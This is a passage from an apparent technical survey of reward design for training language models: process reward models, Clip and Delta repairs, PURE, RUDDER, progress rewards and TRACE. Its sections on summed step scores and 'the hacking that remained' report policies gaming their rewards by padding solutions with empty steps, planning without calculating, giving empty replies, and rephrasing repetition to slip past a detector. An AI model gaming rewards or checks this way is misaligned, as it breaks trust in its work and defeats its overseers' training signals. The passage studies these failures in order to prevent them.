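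The PRM learned to predict the label after each step, using labels only up to the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues ranked finished solutions by the probability that every step was correct, which they computed by multiplying the steps' individual probabilities. Choosing the top-ranked of many attempts solved 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They did not train the solver with reinforcement learning, leaving that to later work.

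Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labelers with sampling. After each step of a solution, a language model writes $N$ continuations to a final answer, and the label depends on how many of the answers are right. The soft estimate is the share of right answers,

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of continuations with the right answer}}{N},$$

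and the hard estimate is 1 if at least one continuation is right and 0 otherwise. With $N = 8$ and two right answers, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

The soft label estimates the return-to-go after the step, so it is a natural candidate for a potential. The hard label is much easier to earn, because one correct continuation is enough. If each of eight continuations has a 10% chance of being right, at least one will be right 57% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues still trained their PRM on hard labels, because these fit the standard training pipeline for language models. Later work cited by Yang and colleagues found that sampled labels are often worse than human ones, and proposed a filter that combines the two.

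Wang, Li and colleagues also used the scores to train Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, using PPO with a reward at the end of every step. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when a learned score for the whole solution was given once at the end. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% with step rewards and to 81.8% with the single reward. These models worked with sequences of at most 512 tokens, which left little room for the failure that appeared next.

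### Rewarding steps that do nothing

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, asked whether a PRM helps when training already rewards right answers. They trained with PPO on the sum of both rewards. If $s_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps, the return is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k + 5 \cdot \text{Correct},$$

where Correct is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A further penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The PRM's labels were hard estimates from eight continuations.

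The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 24.9% of MATH before training. Rewarding only right answers raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training data and fell further later. The model had filled its solutions with short steps that contributed nothing. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), and ended with lines such as "Step nothing" (0.13) and an emoji (0.20). This solution's return was 146.42. No step can score above 1, so it had more than 140 steps. A correct solution of ten steps earns at most 15.

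This has the same structure as the bicycle's circles. A line such as "Step nothing" does not advance the solution, but the policy collects a reward for writing it. If each such line scores $c$, then $n$ of them earn $nc$, which exceeds any fixed reward for the right answer when $n$ is large enough. The policy never returns to exactly the same state, because the text keeps getting longer. But as long as there is room to finish, the chance of success hardly changes, so the extra lines work like a loop.

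Gao and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the PRM's failure to classify meaningless repetition as poor. But a PRM that predicted its labels perfectly would have made the problem worse. The hard label marks whether the right answer can still be reached, and after a useless line it usually can, so a perfect PRM would give that line a score of 1 instead of 0.13.

They confirmed the incentive by padding solutions by hand, for example by adding "Step done" several times to a correct solution about dividing 220 baseball cards. The padded version had a higher total score. Subtracting a penalty for each step did not solve the problem in any of their three tests. Dividing the total by the number of steps failed when the solution repeated its last sentence often enough.

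### Clipping and differencing the scores

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets anything positive to zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

An acceptable step then earns nothing, and a poor one costs something. The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets no score, since the final answer already determines its reward, and the second-to-last step keeps its full score:

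$$r_k = s_k - s_{k+1} \ \text{ for } k < K-1, \qquad r_{K-1} = s_{K-1}, \qquad r_K = 0.$$

Suppose a five-step solution has the scores in the table, and the threshold is 0.8. The last four columns give the return-to-go from each step. It includes the step's own reward but not the reward for the right answer.

| Step | Score | Clip reward | Delta reward | Return-to-go, plain sum | Return-to-go, Clip | Return-to-go, Delta | Return-to-go, Clip then Delta |
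|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 4.20 | −0.20 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 | 3.25 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.25 | 2.35 | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now insert ten useless lines before the last step, each with a score of 0.9. The plain sum rises from 4.2 to 13.2, so a padded solution with a wrong answer beats the original with a right answer, which earns 4.2 + 5 = 9.2. Under Clip, the ten lines add nothing and the total stays at −0.2. Under Delta, the total stays at 0.95, because the scores in the middle cancel:

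$$(s_1 - s_2) + (s_2 - s_3) + \cdots + (s_{K-2} - s_{K-1}) + s_{K-1} = s_1.$$

Between two useless lines with equal scores, the Delta reward is zero, so repeating them no longer adds to the total.

The cancellation resembles that in potential-based shaping, but with the opposite sign. Potential-based shaping rewards the later value minus the earlier one, so its return-to-go subtracts a number that was fixed before the policy chose the step. Delta rewards the earlier score minus the later one, and Gao and colleagues prove that this leaves the step's own score in the return-to-go. Because the step affects that score, Delta can change which step training favors. The possible harm is limited, because scores differ by at most 1 and a right answer earns 5. Training can therefore favor a step for its higher score only if that step lowers the chance of success by less than 20 percentage points.

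Delta also leaves some incentive to delay finishing. After step 4, the policy can write the answer, which has a process return-to-go of 0, or first add a useless line, which has one of 0.9. The line doesn't raise the total, because it lowers the reward for step 4 by 0.9. But PPO weights each step by the rewards from that step onward, so the reduction at step 4 doesn't count against the useless line. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because no score is then above 0. It also puts the whole penalty on the weak third step, as the last column of the table shows.

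The combination had the best greedy accuracy in the experiment. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always picks the most likely next token, and sampled accuracy is its accuracy when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy accuracy on MATH | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
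| With a learned score for the whole solution | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With normalized step scores, after five epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, adding the repaired scores to the reward for right answers raised greedy accuracy on MATH by an average of 0.4 percentage points and sampled accuracy by 1.2. Greedy accuracy fell slightly for one model. The test set has 5,000 problems, so sampling error alone is around 0.6 points for a single accuracy figure. The repairs clearly prevent the collapse, but these results are weak evidence that adding the PRM improves on rewarding right answers alone. Some of the larger gains in the paper compare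 the trained model with the untrained one. For the strongest model, sampled accuracy rose from 52.8% to 81.2%, but training with only the reward for right answers raised it to 80.0%.

### Valuing a solution by its worst step

When people use a PRM to rank solutions, they seldom add up the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, and Wang, Li and colleagues took the lowest. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, applied the second rule to training. Their method, PURE, maximizes the expected score of the worst step,

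$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(s_1, \dots, s_n)\big].$$

If step $w$ is the worst, every step up to and including $w$ has return $s_w$, and every later step has return 0. The earlier steps share the credit or blame because they led to step $w$, while the later steps could not affect it.

In practice, the method uses a smooth version of the minimum. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for low scores,

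$$s_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-s_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-s_j/T)}\; s_i,$$

and then adds up the results as usual. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst score remains. With the five scores from the earlier example and the setting of $T = 0.1$ that Cheng and colleagues used, the total is 0.65, close to the minimum of 0.60. The ten useless lines raise it to 0.72. Padding can therefore still earn a little by diluting the worst step, but the total can never exceed the highest single score.

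They trained a PRM on PRM800K, then trained three base models on about 8,000 MATH problems using three versions of the reward. The first rewarded only correct answers, the second used only the PRM, and the third used the PRM and also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using each run's best saved checkpoint.

| Base model | Before training | Right answers only | PRM only | PRM plus 10% right answers |
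|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The versions with a PRM reached the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems in about 30% as many training steps as the version with right answers only. Summing the scores instead of taking the minimum made training collapse at step 25, even with right answers for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

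The best result in the table, 53.3%, depends heavily on one small benchmark. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the model scored 82.5% with the combined reward and 60.0% with the right-answer reward. That gap accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points between their averages, which are 46.0% and 45.3% without AMC23. The other two models still gain more than 3 points each when AMC23 is excluded. Choosing the best checkpoint also helps the PRM-only runs, because it can exclude their later results.

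### The hacking that remained

Cheng and colleagues found three ways in which policies exploited their PRM.

- **Planning without solving.** With summed scores, the policy learned to describe how it would solve a problem and never do the calculation. In one rollout, three planning steps scored well and several later calculation steps were wrong. The PRM gave the wrong steps negative scores, as it should. Summing still made the planning steps more likely and the incorrect calculation steps less likely, so the policy moved towards planning only. The minimum made every step less likely, the first mistake most of all.
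- **One enormous step.** The training code treated each blank line as the end of a step. In one version, it subtracted the group's average process reward at every step, so of two solutions with the same total, the one with more steps came out worse. The policy stopped writing blank lines and put the whole solution into a single step. Subtracting the average at every token removed this bias.
- **No solution at all.** With the minimum and no right answers, the policy eventually replied "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step from the problem and the text so far, so it cannot take into account that nothing will follow.

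The third problem appeared in every run that relied on the PRM alone. In one run, accuracy fell sharply at training step 270 while the process reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the PRM's architecture, but using the minimum also contributes. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the policy is rewarded for leaving out risky steps, and the safest solution is a single harmless sentence. Summing the step rewards instead encourages the policy to add harmless steps.

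Giving right answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented the empty replies but did not make training stable at every setting. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run on Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, which the answer checker rewarded, and accuracy collapsed within five updates. Treating such solutions as wrong helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

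### DeepSeek-R1's case against process rewards

The best-known argument against using PRMs comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by GRPO with rewards only for right answers and correct formatting. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning, either for steps or for whole solutions. The paper's reasons are that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

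According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek also reported that it gave up on PRMs early in the project because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The policy that stopped writing blank lines illustrates the first difficulty.

R1-Zero did well without step scores. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that process rewards are unnecessary when the base model is strong enough to find right answers by itself, though they might still have sped up training. The length of the run also shows why reward hacking is a concern. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 solutions each, while the PRM-only run of Cheng and colleagues, which also used 512 solutions per step, failed at step 270. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general helpfulness and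 safety in one stage of training the later R1 model, but limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because longer use might lead to hacking.

Smaller studies have also reported failures. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several ways of splitting solutions into steps and scoring them, including a language-model judge, fixed rules and the model's own uncertainty. None gave a useful learning signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets, and the scores that looked plausible worked only for one kind of task. *Thyme* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images, found that rewarding the quality of the whole thinking process, as judged by a general vision-language model, lowered performance. Neither study reports using a PRM trained on labeled steps like PRM800K, so their results are better evidence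 against improvised step scores than against the kind Cheng and colleagues used.

Their experiment is the strongest evidence for process rewards here, particularly the threefold gain in speed. It supports using them only when the scores are combined in a bounded way and there are enough right answers to stop the policy from exploiting the scores. It used models with at most seven billion parameters and runs of at most 1,000 steps, so it doesn't resolve DeepSeek's objection about scale.

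### Wrong scores and wrong totals

We can tell the two kinds of error apart by asking whether the policy could still exploit the reward if every score were right. It could with "Step nothing", because the right answer is still reachable after that line. The mistake there is adding the scores. A PRM that judged "Happy Birthday" as a complete solution, however, would give it a very low score, which would remove the reward for writing it.

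Several recent methods try to make the scores more accurate. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels for proof steps from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and trains a verifier that reads ordinary language. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels a step by whether it follows from the steps before it. Such labels avoid a flaw in the hard estimate, which can label a wrong step correct if one continuation recovers from it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scores with programmed checks on each step, on the grounds that a PRM again allows the gaming that verifiable rewards had prevented.

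A policy could exploit the sum of step scores even if the scores were more accurate. Repeating a valid step is usually valid too, so a perfect validity check would keep rewarding the repetition. A PRM could instead be trained to detect redundant steps. The labeling guide of *VersaPRM* (2025) has a separate grade for steps that are correct but unnecessary, and if that grade earned nothing, "Step done" would no longer earn a reward. But the guide also gives its top grade to a reasonable attempt that leads in the wrong direction, so a policy rewarded with the sum of the grades could still increase its return by making repeated reasonable false starts.

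## Rewarding the change in predicted success: RUDDER and progress rewards

The line "Step nothing" earned reward because the right answer was still reachable after it. If a step earns only the change in the chance of success, a useless line earns about zero, however often the policy repeats it. Three systems, for games, mathematics and web search, apply this idea by predicting the outcome of an attempt after every step and rewarding the step for the change in the prediction. They differ in how they make the prediction and in whether they also credit a step with the changes that follow it.

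### Two ways in which delay hurts

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the two standard ways of estimating how good an action is. Temporal-difference learning, which includes Q-learning and Sarsa, updates each estimate using the estimate one step later. Monte Carlo learning updates estimates after the episode ends, using the return the agent received.

In temporal-difference learning, information about a late reward travels back one step per attempt and gets weaker on the way. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct an estimate can grow exponentially with the delay. The number also depends on the learning rate. Suppose an agent always follows the same path, the reward at the end is 1, and every entry in the value table starts at zero. If each entry is the plain average of its past targets, the entry ten steps before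 the last needs over 20,000 attempts to reach 0.5. If each update instead moves the entry a tenth of the way to its target, the same entry needs just over 100 attempts, but random variation in rewards never averages out completely.

Monte Carlo learning has no such lag, but its estimates are noisy because the return includes the effects of every chance event after the action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a watch repairer who has to decide whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. Each sale also has a delivery cost that depends partly on the weather. To learn about the brand from total profits, the repairer has to average out the weather's effect over many sales. A model trained on completed deliveries could instead detect bad weather and attribute the extra cost to it.

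### RUDDER moves the reward to the steps that earned it

RUDDER trains such a model on whole attempts:

1. Collect finished attempts and their returns.
2. Train an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, to predict the final return after every step.
3. Reward each step with the prediction after it minus the prediction before it.
4. At the end, add the actual return minus the last prediction.

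Suppose the shopping agent succeeds in five steps, and the network's predictions are 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 1. The prediction before the first step counts as 0.

| Step | Prediction after it | RUDDER's reward | This and all later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for kettles | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Open a page about toasters | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Open the right kettle's page | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Choose the wrong color | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
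| Correct the color and buy | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The rewards add up to 1, the original return, and the final correction is 0. If the order had been wrong despite the same predictions, the correction would have been −1 and the total would have been 0. RUDDER thus preserves the total reward of every attempt, so the optimal policies stay the same even if the predictions are poor.

This is closely related to potential-based shaping with $\gamma = 1$. RUDDER adds the change in the prediction to the original reward at every step and subtracts the last prediction at the end. The prediction acts as a potential that depends on the history and falls to zero when the attempt is over. The last column of the table is therefore the return minus the prediction before the step. Using it as the weight in a policy gradient would only change the baseline, and the toaster detour would still get 0.8.

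The simplest form of RUDDER uses the third column alone. This is correct, up to a baseline, if the expected reward for each step is

$$q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the action value in the original task. All later rewards then average zero, whatever the agent did, and the agent can judge an action by averaging its immediate reward. Here the later rewards happened to be positive because the attempt succeeded. In failed attempts from the same point they would be negative.

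If the predictions are wrong, the later rewards no longer average zero, and an agent that ignores them can prefer the wrong action. The guarantee about optimal policies doesn't cover such an agent, because it applies to agents that maximize the total reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore also describe versions that estimate the later rewards or learn from the redistributed reward with Q-learning.

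The network must also assign credit early, but if the last page says "order complete", it could predict the return from that page alone and ignore the steps that led there. To prevent this, RUDDER feeds the network the differences between successive steps, so that no single input sums up the past. The network's memory also helps, because errors in two successive predictions tend to be similar and cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

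### RUDDER's results

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks with adjustable reward delays. In one, an agent on a grid can defuse a bomb for a late reward or run away for a smaller immediate one. In another, only the first choice matters, but the final reward also includes many unrelated random amounts. RUDDER learned significantly faster than temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods at every delay, over 100 trials each, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

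The third task compares RUDDER with reward shaping. The correct first two moves lose 50 points immediately and earn 150 at step 20, while all other moves earn 50 immediately. RUDDER learned faster than three forms of potential-based shaping, even though their potentials came from the same reward redistribution. The paper's explanation is that shaping leaves the original late reward in place. The algebra above suggests a more specific reason. With the right potential, shaping also cancels the late reward, but the agent still has to learn from sums of later rewards, whereas with RUDDER it can judge each action by its immediate reward.

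The evidence from 52 Atari games is weaker. With RUDDER added, PPO learned faster on 32 games and slower on 20, and its final score was higher on 29 and lower on 23. A split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time if each game were a coin toss. RUDDER did considerably better on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected because high scores depend on a delayed reward. In Bowling, for example, it moved the final score back to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers also warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, that the network performs poorly on very long sequences, and that prediction errors can create misleading rewards.

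### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, applied the same kind of reward to mathematical solutions. They reward a step by how much it changes the chance that another policy, the prover, would finish the solution correctly. If the prover succeeds in 30% of its attempts before a step and 50% after it, the step's progress is 0.2. A verifier is trained to predict this change using labels from sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*.

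The progress of step $a_h$ in state $s_h$ is its advantage under the prover $\mu$, written $A^\mu(s_h, a_h)$. In text generation, the current state and the step fully determine the next state, so this advantage equals $V^\mu(s_{h+1}) - V^\mu(s_h)$, a difference of potentials with $\gamma = 1$.

The potential is not always zero at the end, because a finished solution has value 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This does not change the best policy. If $R$ is the outcome reward, the progress of all steps sums to $R - V^\mu(s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the problem by itself. Adding $\alpha$ times this sum to the outcome reward only multiplies that reward by $1 + \alpha$ and subtracts a constant.

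But Setlur and colleagues do not credit a step with the sum. Their policy gradient for the learner $\pi$ is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\,\big(Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^\mu(s_h, a_h)\big),$$

averaged over solutions. The term $Q^\pi$ includes everything that happens later, while $A^\mu$ covers only the step itself. The reason is that the training objective adds up progress over states visited by the previous version of the policy. The gradient treats those states as fixed, so it ignores how a step affects the progress that later steps can make.

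If the gradient did include later progress, the expected weight would be

$$Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) + \alpha\big(Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) - V^\mu(s_h)\big) = (1+\alpha)\,Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) - \alpha V^\mu(s_h).$$

The last term is a baseline, so the prover would not affect the expected direction of the update. With immediate credit it does, which can help when rewards are sparse. If the learner never solves a problem, $Q^\pi$ is zero everywhere, but a prover that sometimes solves it can still distinguish good steps from bad ones.

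As with other potentials, immediate credit also removes the guarantee. Suppose a problem has two possible approaches:

- After approach A, everyone succeeds 60% of the time, whatever they do next.
- After approach B, the right next step always leads to success and any other step fails. The prover finds the right step 10% of the time, and the learner has come to find it every time.

The learner should choose B, which now succeeds 100% of the time. Without the shared term $-\alpha V^\mu$, the training weights are $0.6 + 0.6\alpha$ for A and $1 + 0.1\alpha$ for B, so training favors A if $\alpha$ is above 0.8. The prover's estimate of B is correct for the prover, but the learner has become better at using B.

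### Why the prover should be neither too weak nor too strong

If the prover is the learner itself, the weight becomes $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi - \alpha V^\pi$, and the expected update points in the same direction as with outcome rewards alone. Accurate estimates of the learner's own advantages can still reduce noise, as they did in the toy problem with 100 choices, but they provide no information about a problem the learner never solves.

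A very weak prover fails from almost every state, and a very strong prover succeeds from almost every state, even after a useless step, so a single step hardly changes either prover's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the learner with a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The learner produced only rephrasings of the question. A strong prover can still succeed after a rephrasing, so this is the same failure as "Step nothing".

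Letting the learner try $K$ times and keeping the best answer gives a stronger prover. If the learner succeeds with probability $p$, this best-of-$K$ prover succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^K$. The table shows how much higher the chance of success is after a good step than after a bad one, for provers of different strengths.

| Learner's success after the good and bad step | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
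|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 20 points | 28 points | 0.1 points |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 3.8 points | 20 points |

The best prover therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the learner. In tests where a small model searched for solutions using progress scores, the best-of-4 prover did better than the best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers.

However, a strong prover does not necessarily help the learner improve. Setlur and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much one update improves the learner, assuming values are known exactly. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more across the learner's possible steps, and falls when they conflict with the learner's own advantages. A prover weaker than the learner can have advantages that vary across these steps without conflicting with the learner's.

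In a toy task, a policy trained with progress rewards had to write a hidden sequence of five tokens. With a prover of intermediate strength, it reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates. Weaker and stronger provers did not help, and training on the outcome alone was ineffective.

They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Compared with outcome rewards alone, adding progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth as many training steps. Earlier work had gained only 1% to 2% from automatically labeled step rewards. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both learners, even though both soon outperformed it. The step counts exclude training the verifier, which requires the prover to continue many partial solutions.

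Setlur and colleagues kept the prover fixed during training and left open how best to change it as the learner improves. This could matter for the two approaches above, because a prover that learned to use approach B would stop steering the learner away from it.

### TRACE: credit for each tool call

Sampling continuations takes a lot of computation for an agent that may make dozens of tool calls, and it is often impossible on a live website. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses neither continuations nor a trained verifier. Its agents answer questions by searching a document collection, opening pages and finding text in them. The correct answer is short and known during training. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the initial model computes how likely that answer is, given the transcript so far.

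Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens after $k$ calls. This number is at most zero, and the remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$. The value of the transcript and the credit for the next call are

$$V_k = \log\frac{d_0}{d_k}, \qquad \delta_k = V_{k+1} - V_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Halving the gap always earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the same absolute reduction earns more when the gap is smaller. In one pair of examples, two calls each raised the log-probability by about 3.55. The call that reduced the gap from about 5.1 to 1.6 earned 1.18, while the one that reduced it from about 10.7 to 7.1 earned 0.41.

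These credits telescope, so useless calls cannot increase their total. But a search can get too little credit if its results become useful only when the agent opens a page. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and those of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. It also adds a share of the outcome advantage to the last few calls.

In one successful attempt, the agent had to identify the manager of a suicide-prevention program for the British rail industry. The last column shows the effect of the averaging on the credits that Tao and colleagues report, before any outcome advantage is added.

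| Tool call | Its own credit | Averaged credit |
|---|---|---|
| First call | 1.63 | 0.06 |
| Opens a page without the answer | −1.03 | 0.82 |
| Opens another page without the answer | −1.04 | 2.11 |
| Opens the page that names the manager | 6.05 | 6.05 |

The two unhelpful pages now earn positive credit because they came just before the helpful one. An empty call inserted before the last call would earn a credit of 2.69. So the protection against padding applies only to the original one-step credits, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge.

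For tool calls, the final training weight is the usual GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times the turn credit. TRACE does not subtract a group average from the turn credits, so they remain even when all eight attempts fail and the GRPO advantage is zero. Agents can learn from a failed attempt that found useful evidence. But the policy-invariance theorem does not apply because TRACE, like progress rewards, credits calls mainly for nearby changes.

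Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions that required several documents, allowing up to 60 tool calls per attempt. The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions with a fixed document collection. The average also includes three benchmarks that require searching the open web. GSPO and GiGRPO are variants of GRPO.

| Training | 4B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B model, average | 30B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B model, average |
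|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 13.4% | 8.4% | 16.7% |
| GRPO | 30.0% | 29.5% | 36.4% | 32.5% |
| GSPO | 29.7% | 28.2% | 39.7% | 33.3% |
| GiGRPO | 27.7% | 26.5% | 33.0% | 29.7% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 34.0% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models comes from reinforcement learning with the outcome reward. TRACE adds about 6 points to GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus and about 3 points to GSPO with the larger model. It also scores highest among the trained variants on each of the other three benchmarks. Tao and colleagues caution that their controlled ablations are single training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

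With moderate averaging windows, the smaller model scored 34.7% and 35.6%, but with the longest window tested it scored 28.9%, below plain GRPO. Weighting the turn credits too heavily also reduced the gain. Using the plain change in log-probability instead of the logarithm of the gap gave 32.4%, so much of the benefit depends on how TRACE scales the credits.

Zhang warns that scores from critics, process reward models and policy ratios only predict success, and don't establish what caused it unless checked against continuations or interventions. TRACE's scores need the same check. In one failed attempt, the agent had already gathered the evidence for the right answer. It then searched an incomplete page for a surname, found no match, and wrongly concluded that nobody in the group had that name. The search received a credit of −4.05, although it was a reasonable check and the mistake was in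 the conclusion.

Tao and colleagues limit their claims to short, known answers. A software task can have many correct patches, so the probability of one patch would be a poor measure of progress towards the others.

### How much data outcome rewards need

RUDDER and the progress methods learn faster than their outcome-only baselines in most of these tests, but this does not mean that outcomes contain too little information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from only the total reward of each attempt takes more data than learning from the reward of each step by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

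Their method uses least squares to choose, from a set of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. It then trains a policy on these estimated rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reports that researchers used such least-squares fits after RUDDER, along with simpler schemes such as dividing the return equally among all steps.

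Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected return and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its return under the estimated rewards. With $N$ recorded attempts of $H$ steps each, the error satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The attempts must all come from one fixed policy. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in some state and how often the recorded policy does.

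Suppose an agent makes 20 two-way choices, each right choice adds 0.05 to the total, and the state records only how many choices the agent has made. If the data come from an agent that flips a coin for each choice, the best policy makes each right choice twice as often, so $C = 2$. The best policy gets all 20 choices right in one attempt $2^{20}$ times as often, or about a million times. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals might depend on this much larger ratio, but Jia and colleagues show that the smaller one is enough.

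Errors in the step rewards could cancel in the totals. For example, the estimate might be 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at the next. But if many different attempts pass through the same state, the errors before that state have to cancel the errors after it in every combination, so the total error up to that state must be nearly the same for all routes. When actions have fixed effects, the remaining error is then approximately a difference of potentials, which doesn't change which policy is best.

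This argument requires different routes to reach the same state, which never happens in text because the state contains the whole history. Jia and colleagues note, in discussing training on preferences, that the coverage coefficient for tokens is then essentially the same as the one for complete attempts. In the example with 20 choices, $C$ rises from 2 to about a million. Outcome rewards are still no worse than step rewards up to polynomial factors, but under this guarantee both could need an enormous amount of data.

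The step rewards in this comparison are the true rewards of the task, which add up to the total. For the kettle purchase, they are 0 at every turn but the last, so they add no information beyond the outcome. But a human label that marks the first wrong step, or a prover's chance of success, can contain information that the recorded outcomes don't.

Jia and colleagues prove that a policy that maximizes the *total* of any prover's advantages also maximizes the original reward. Using the prover's chances of success instead can lead to a worse policy. The two approaches from the earlier example illustrate both results. Adding the prover's chances after each of the two steps gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for B, so A looks better. Adding the changes in those chances gives 0.6 for A and 1 for B, each minus the prover's chance at the start, so B correctly looks better. The theorem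 doesn't cover the gradient of Setlur and colleagues, which credits each step only with its own advantage.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step rewards in practice probably comes from limits of the algorithms. Their proof assumes that one can find the best-fitting reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it. GRPO does neither, since it gives every step of an attempt the same weight. A method such as RUDDER could therefore learn faster from the same outcomes.

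The theorem also assumes a fixed set of recorded attempts, and Jia and colleagues leave learning from new attempts to future work. An agent that has never bought the right kettle has only zero rewards in its record, so a reward function that is zero everywhere fits the record perfectly, and RUDDER's network would likewise learn to predict zero. A prover that sometimes succeeds, or a reference model with access to the correct answer, can still provide a signal.

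## Fixed bonuses for turns and milestones in tool-using agents

When an agent rarely succeeds, designers can choose events that usually come before success, such as a completed subgoal or a working tool call, and attach a fixed reward to each. This requires neither a prover nor a known answer, but the agent may learn to collect these rewards repeatedly without finishing the task. The bicycle agent rode in circles because it was rewarded for moving toward the goal and not penalized for moving away, and tool-using agents can get into similar loops.

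### How often to reward

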